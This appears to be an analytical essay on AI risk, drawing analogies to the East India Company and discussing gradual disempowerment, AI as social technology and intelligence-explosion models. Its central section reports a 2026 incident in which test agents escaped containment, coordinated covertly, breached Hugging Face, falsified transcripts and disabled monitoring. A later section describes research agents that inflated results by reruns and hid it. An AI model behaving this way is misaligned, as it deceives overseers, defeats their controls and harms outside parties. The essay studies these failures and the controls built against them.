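The most common reply to the argument from corporations is that an institution can act only through people. Suppose a harmful secret order needs 500 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The order then has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of staying secret, or about 0.7 per cent. If copies of one AI model fill all 500 posts and always respond alike, that chance rises to 99 per cent.

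Human employees are not independent either. Nearly all of the Company's senior staff in Calcutta profited from its abuses, so few had a reason to expose them. J.C. signed only with initials, and Bolts published only after the Company had thrown him out. Indian soldiers fought the Company's wars for a century before the revolt of 1857, and many helped suppress it.

People can also refuse good orders. The officials who ignored the ban on presents and the councillors who arrested Pigot used the same freedom to disobey that a whistleblower uses. Obedient AI agents would have stopped taking presents when the shareholders told them to. Replacing people with such agents would remove a check on leaders who intend harm, but also a source of misconduct that leaders oppose.

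AI agents are also much easier to multiply than employees. A recruit to the Company spent five years as a "writer", or clerk, and three as a "factor" before becoming a merchant. A firm can copy an AI agent for the cost of the computing power. But Grace notes that the income from AI labour will probably go to the systems' owners. More copies would then make the owners more powerful, and the systems would have no obvious way to accumulate resources.

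### Gradual Disempowerment

Even owners who remain in charge may stop needing other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence this way without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and so fail if they treat people too badly. The need for human work is easy to overlook, they write, because "we have never seen its absence".

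In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income shrinks, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less attentive to their citizens. Competition would push firms and governments in this direction even if nobody wanted the result, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but no longer decide much,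 from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet even their basic needs.

If past technologies worked out well because institutions still needed people, the historical record may not transfer to AI, which could remove that need.

The Company offers some support for the idea that institutions treat people better when they need them. While it depended on the nawab's permission and paid for cloth with imported silver, it had to offer Bengal something in exchange. Once it could tax Bengal by force, it no longer had to, and its conduct became much worse. But the Company still needed living peasants to grow crops and pay taxes, and that need did not save them. The officials who made the decisions expected to be back in England before the damage hurt the Company. So an institution's need for people may protect those people only if the decision-makers will suffer when they do.

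Oil states are mixed evidence as well. Norway has remained a democracy with generous public services, but it was already democratic when it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. After a windfall, it may be much easier to keep good institutions than to build them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes, new taxes or a change of government long before people had lost the means to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as companies that profit from replacing people use the proceeds to influence politics and public opinion. The Company used its profits in this way for generations. Parliament eventually brought it under control,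 but did not rely on the Company's employees to form its views, as future legislators might rely on AI advisers.

### AI as a social technology

A different school agrees that AI resembles institutions but denies that it resembles agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues described large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and placed them in a line that includes writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. People find such large systems hard to think about, so they turn them into characters, speaking of what the market "wants" or of a chatbot as someone to talk to.

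The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the comparison between AI and institutions in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider it a "category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. In their view, a language model is a "coarse-graining" of its training text, a simplified summary that keeps some features and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are coarse-grainings too.

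Farrell and Shalizi recommend asking what each summary leaves out and who gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar difficulty describing what AI systems are doing to them.

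This approach explains part of the Bengal famine better than a story about a ruthless agent does. In February 1771, officials in Calcutta reported to London that revenue had risen slightly despite the famine. The figure was accurate, but it left out the deaths, and the violence that Hastings later admitted had kept collections up. Farrell and Shalizi give a similar example from Maoist China, where provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

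Their essay also gives a reason to doubt that AI will replace officials wholesale. They argue that bureaucracies are frustrating largely because they have to satisfy conflicting demands that can't be measured on a common scale, and that a better machine would not remove the conflict. But the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on wholesale replacement. A state could keep its human judges and planners and still depend far less on its citizens if machines did most of the taxable work and most of the policing.

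If Farrell and Shalizi are right, two of the proposed disanalogies, goal-directedness and resistance to correction, are properties of the people and organisations that use AI. The records of markets and bureaucracies, which include famines, would then transfer fairly well. A LessWrong post, *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell*, objects that this view treats AI only as a powerful tool and not as a highly capable autonomous agent.

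The objection is especially strong for agentic AI. A language model on its own may be a summary of human writing, but an agent built on one also chooses actions. A social technology can also have dangerous goals, as the East India Company, a joint-stock company, did when it conquered Bengal. The company's goals came from its shareholders and staff, though, and it is still an open question whether AI agents could ever have goals that did not come from anyone using them.

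### What AI agents would have to do

Incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can help answer that question, but a harmful act by an agent does not settle it, since the Company did terrible things while pursuing the goal its owners had given it. Evidence against Farrell and Shalizi would have to show that agents have aims their instructions and training targets don't explain.

| What to check | Would support the social-technology view | Would count against it |
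|---|---|---|
| Source of the aim | The harmful act serves the assigned task or the way developers score it | Agents pursue the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks |
| Persistence | A small change in the instructions removes the behaviour | Agents find new routes when people block the old ones |
| Cost | Agents drop the behaviour when it interferes with their task | Agents sacrifice the task to continue |
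| Concealment | Agents act alike whether or not they expect an inspection | Agents hide the behaviour only when they expect one |

No single row is decisive. For example, an agent might hide a shortcut because the developers' scoring penalises it. That would be deceptive, but the agent would not need any aim of its own to do it. If agents from different developers showed several of the signs together, their behaviour would be hard to explain without treating the agents as having goals.

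Testing the reply about human staff requires different evidence, about how agents behave in groups. Agents would provide some of the protection that human employees do if they often refused harmful orders and reported one another's misconduct to people, and did so independently, but not if copies of a model nearly always went along with each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* could be right even if every agent behaved perfectly, so the relevant evidence there is whether governments and firms become less responsive to people as they need less human labor.

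To find out what the £80,468 was for, the Parliament of 1695 had to send the Company's governor to the Tower of London and then promise him immunity. Researchers investigating an AI agent have an advantage, because they can put the same agent through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to see what its behaviour depends on. This works only if the agent can't tell the repeats from a real situation.

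## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: the record of AI agents themselves

Software resisted removal long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Each copy checked whether another was already running on the machine. Morris expected administrators to block the program by faking a positive result, so he wrote it to stay one time in seven even when the check was positive. According to the appeal court's 1991 opinion in *United States v. Morris*, he underestimated how often copies would make this check. After 70 positive checks, a machine would have about ten extra copies, and many machines became too slow to use. The program, which became known as the Morris worm, reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then online.

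Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took captured copies apart and circulated repairs within a day or two. Administrators restarted their machines, which erased the running copies, and installed the repairs to keep new ones out. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team.

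The worm resisted removal because Morris designed it to. Its method never changed, which made it more like a CFC molecule than a rabbit, and researchers who understood one copy understood them all. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found new routes when old ones closed, though nobody had written instructions for them to do so.

### A message board nobody planned

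In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several of its models with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret code, or flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared internal server. The agents used that server to leave each other messages.

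Two detailed accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning through a problem.

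| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the same server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server; OpenAI opens a security investigation, then rebuilds the server, which happens to wipe the messages |
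| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests; within a day, new agents are exchanging messages again |
| 10–12 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and spread through the company's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 13–19 July | Agents work their way into OpenAI's own networks and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face, which it makes public |

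About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, running with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Late on 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

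The agents quickly developed something like an organisation. One agent with an especially large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had taken on work that originated with it. Agents specialised, asked others to stay off shared equipment, and devised a way of signing messages after some had impersonated others. They also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to stop. As a group, they still achieved things that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

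### What the agents were trying to do

Many ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. The agents spent the next several days trying to pass this check by deception, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, and their scores did not improve.

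The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other attempts at the test that would reveal how the scorer worked. Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers, and OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a main motive, but Wijk and colleagues judge that understanding the scorer mattered more. In each account, the aim came from the task and how the agents expected developers to score it. That fits the view of Farrell and Shalizi, who doubt that AI models will develop motives of their own.

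Some of the behaviour is harder to fit to that view. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks in order to give the others information. Some looked for agents that had nearly exhausted their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. Helping this group was an unintended goal that no one had assigned, but it had a plausible source in the agents' training. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on certain tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised messages began as a spillover from that training.

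At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done. About 7 per cent succeeded in parts of the record, by making the transcript show one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small trials. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a falsified transcript would also mislead a human reader.

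The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A fixed drive to break out should be harder to suppress, so the agents' behaviour looks more like extreme cheating on a test than rebellion, although Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion either way.

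These conclusions about motive need some caution. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

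### Agents that refused

Some of the agents refused to take part in the attack. This bears on the common objection that AI differs from institutions because human staff can refuse harmful orders or expose them. After seeing what the others were doing, one agent wrote in its chain of thought, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Another declined to join because the attack was off-task and unethical. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, and one group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset under false pretences.

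These agents were heavily outnumbered, as more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but expected it to help the group. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover harm to a real company. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Human organisations have similar problems with people who sound official, but their staff do not usually treat any colleague's message as an order from the employer.

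The refusals show that some agents still observed ethical limits, but those refusals did not alert OpenAI to the attack. OpenAI learned of it from a security alert on 19 July, by which time agents had gained control of one of its own research clusters.

### What people missed

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The people who handled the server crash in July did not know how significant this was. They removed exposed credentials, closed a security hole and rebuilt the server, then allowed testing to resume. These repairs did not change the agents' tendency to look for routes. The new agents had no access to the wiped messages, but they discovered for themselves that they could communicate through the server.

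OpenAI also had automated systems that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. These systems covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate by running the system on an incident it already understood, so the estimate is a better guide to whether the system would catch a similar incident than to whether it would catch a new kind.

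Much of the attack ended by luck. Early on 12 July, a large number of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The damage was limited, and very minor compared with the ozone hole or the Bengal famine. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI says its own customers' data was safe. The speed is more worrying. Agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers little more than thirty hours after the discovery of the credentials. The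 alert came 68 days after the first note between agents.

That is extremely fast compared with past corrections, which took decades in the case of CFCs, but it was far too slow for events that unfolded in hours. Much of the delay also had an ordinary institutional cause. The warning existed but did not reach the people who could act on it.

### The pauses and the new controls

OpenAI quarantined the research model and stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers until it had checked each kind of work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold too. It was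 also responding to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

The announcement extended monitoring to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Competitors that skip it would save that computing power, so it is unclear how widely this kind of correction will spread without a legal requirement.

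The new arrangements failed an early test. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in a network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but shutdown was now the weak point. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time until 1 October.

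Later that autumn, OpenAI published more demanding controls. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

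To fix the stopping problem, OpenAI built a central switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the switch can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the switch fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and make that decision. The switch works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it could not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere.

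OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together on 18 November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has got online. OpenAI's reason is that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself.

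But isolation ends when a model starts doing useful work. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use the model outside the sealed environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, and at that stage it relies more on alignment and monitoring, which it trusts less during training. Farmers could get what they wanted from rabbits kept behind a fence, but an agent needs outside access to book travel or repair a live website.

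OpenAI has had some success with better monitoring of such work. When it replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. But agents inside the company have also interfered with monitoring, which a chemical such as a CFC cannot do. OpenAI discovered in October that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

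### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the court agrees, the break-in was not strictly a technological surprise, because somebody should have seen it coming. The individual steps surprised people at OpenAI, but its staff had observed agents evading restrictions six weeks earlier.

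The state is asking the court to end the practices it considers unlawful, order the surrender of any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but it had made only 27 of these public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to provide details about "the full universe of incidents". A count of OpenAI's incidents based on public reports could therefore be too low by a factor of three, even before allowing for escapes that nobody noticed.

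### How general the behaviour is

TechSpot lists several incidents besides the break-in, including one in June in which an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The authorities heard about it in September. Anthropic, a rival developer, has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. So the cause can't lie only in one company's server or one unreleased model.

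The tendency to cheat is also much older than these models. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. About a decade ago, according to OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to finish a boat race in a game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead. Most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but they have become more complex as models have become more capable. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Another, according to TechSpot, made a researcher's access key public while trying to cheat at proving a theorem.

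Agents also cooperated secretly outside ExploitGym. OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents collaborated despite having no tools for teamwork. The more severe kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one training run. Once agents can see each other's methods, a cheat that one agent finds can spread to all of them.

The number of agents that see each cheat affects whether cheating spreads. As a rough illustration, suppose 40 per cent of the agents that see a cheat copy it, and each copy is visible to a new set of agents. If two agents see each cheat, it leads to 0.8 new ones on average and the chain tends to die out. If three see it, the average is 1.2 and cheating spreads. Real networks are messier, because the same agent may see several copies and some agents would have cheated anyway. Hundreds of agents could see each discovery on the Hugging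 Face agents' message board.

The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's instructions and software suggests that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. OpenAI now also rewards models during training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. These remedies address failures OpenAI has already seen, and the company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

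In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is more direct evidence about resistance to correction. Critics object that the instructions in these tests often don't make clear whether the model should finish its task or allow the shutdown.

### Why the record is hard to use as a base rate

The rate of attack in the Hugging Face case depends on what one counts, so the reference-class problem arises even within a single week at a single company. If "tens of thousands" is accurate, OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the tests, and the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. Among agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent were attackers. If one counts batches of tests instead of agents, there was one attack among an unknown number of batches.

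The 700 attackers also provide much less evidence than 700 independent agents would, because nearly all were copies of one model and they read the same messages. If the correlation between any two of them was 0.5, the formula for observations with a shared cause implies that they provide about as much evidence as two independent agents. The same reasoning applies to good behaviour, so a million trouble-free sessions with one model are weak evidence about the next model.

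The record is also short. If we date capable agents from the beginning of 2025, they have had about two years without a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives a one-in-four chance of one in the third year. That estimate mostly shows how little two years can establish, and it should not be read as a forecast. With so little evidence, it makes sense to combine the agents' own record with the longer history of other technologies.

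Successive models may behave too differently to pool their records. In a later OpenAI test, even a single model's rate of attacking the systems around it differed more than a hundredfold between settings. Training can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, because training had rewarded some of them. No one had intended to train a model to look for weaknesses in its surroundings.

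Outside researchers could learn more from each incident if they had wider access. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have replaced the model, but findings about the cause, unlike a bare count of incidents, could still apply to the next one.

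Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test and planned their actions around the scorer they expected. OpenAI calls such reasoning about the training or testing process "metagaming". In July it led agents to behave worse, but a model that expected to be checked for misconduct could use the same reasoning to behave well only during the check.

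Let *s* be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, *a* the rate at which it misbehaves in those, and *b* the rate in the rest. The rate that researchers measure is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose researchers find that a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of test scenarios. If it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a scenario as a test, that is its true rate under those conditions. But if it recognised nine scenarios in ten as tests and always behaved well in them, it would have to misbehave in 30 per cent of the others to produce the same result. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not show which is the case. Researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or records of how it behaves in real use.

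## Tests of AI doing AI research: a technology that improves itself

AI systems can work on improving AI, whereas Australia's rabbits became resistant to myxomatosis through natural selection. Developers already use agents to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next model, and some expect agents to do all of this work. If they do, past experience could become a poor guide because the technology would keep changing. How quickly it changes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to achieve.

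### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument that AI could improve itself in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

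The argument leaves out the size and timing of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better still, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

### The condition for acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) replace Good's assumption with something researchers can try to measure. They imagine AI systems that can do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so doubling efficiency roughly doubles the research workforce. But each new improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out.

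Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *A* is efficiency and *R* is total research, then

*A* ∝ *R*ʳ, and *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

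| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if *r* = 2 | Time taken if *r* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |
| First ten together | 40 months | 1,023 years |

With *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must break down before then. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden add an upper limit on software efficiency and allow for the effort wasted as more researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

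The simple version also ignores the computing power (compute) that experiments need. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If that product measures research effort and compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases effort by only 46 per cent. The threshold for *r* then rises from 1 to about 1.8. Even with *r* = 2, the second doubling would take 11.6 months instead of 8.5.

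Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as software improves. That has been true in the past, but it may not hold for experiments that only produce useful results at full scale.

Measuring *r* is also difficult because compute has grown quickly while algorithms have improved. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale doesn't change much in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them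 to publish the data.

### Machine tools, chips and Moore's law

For centuries, people have used technologies to make better versions of the same technologies. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes for cutting accurate screws. A long screw guides such a lathe, so a lathe that cut a better screw could supply a part for a better lathe. In 1971 Intel began selling its first microprocessor, with about 2,300 transistors, which engineers had laid out by hand. Some chips now have tens of billions, and nobody could design them without software running on earlier chips.

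Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-measured example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

These figures don't show that *r* was below 1, so they don't prove that diminishing returns would stop such feedback. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, which is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. If chips had done all the research on chips, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated. The second assumption is false, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Bloom and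 colleagues also found much steeper diminishing returns in the American economy as a whole.

What kept chips from improving themselves faster and faster was mostly the work that design software could not do. Engineers still had to invent new manufacturing processes, and companies had to train more engineers and build more factories. The size of this brake follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one slow step limits a whole program. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

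1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*].

Speeding up half of a job a hundredfold makes the whole job only about twice as fast. Speeding up 90 per cent of it by the same factor makes the whole job about 9 times as fast, and speeding up 99 per cent makes it about 50 times as fast. Moore's law is therefore good evidence about AI research in which people still do a substantial part of the work, but much weaker evidence about research done without people.

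*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production. Both kinds of chip feedback are delayed until new equipment or factories are built, but a better training algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes a thorough case against the claim that AI's general intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. Such sustained acceleration is rare, so Thorstad asks for strong evidence and finds that Good's successors have supplied little. Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that hardware eventually meets physical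 limits. Intelligence may also grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in programs' ratings.

The chess example is a weaker objection than it sounds. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent against them at any level, so steady rating gains can take a program from losing to everyone to beating everyone. The objections about ideas and slow steps are stronger, but how much they matter depends on *r* and on how much of the work AI can do, both of which are empirical questions.

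Thorstad also sets a higher standard than a forecaster of surprises needs. In the example with *r* = 2, efficiency rises 32-fold in the first five doublings, which take less than three years. If growth then stopped for good, Thorstad would be right that there had been no sustained explosion, but regulators would still have spent those years dealing with a technology that was changing faster than any they had handled before.

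### Tests of agents working alone

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could make a research discovery by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and tested two models that had never seen the paper on it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. (Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.) The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

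Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had learned before the test. Owen (2026), the full report, gives a figure of 2 per cent for Fable 5.

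Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, a useless method's best score in 20 runs will on average be almost two points above its mean. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out.

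GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both newer models, came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up the test. They had probably seen the human paper in training, so their task was closer to carrying out a known idea than inventing one. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several poor results. Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty, since Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

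In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues set agents a less defined task. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When automated reviews pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

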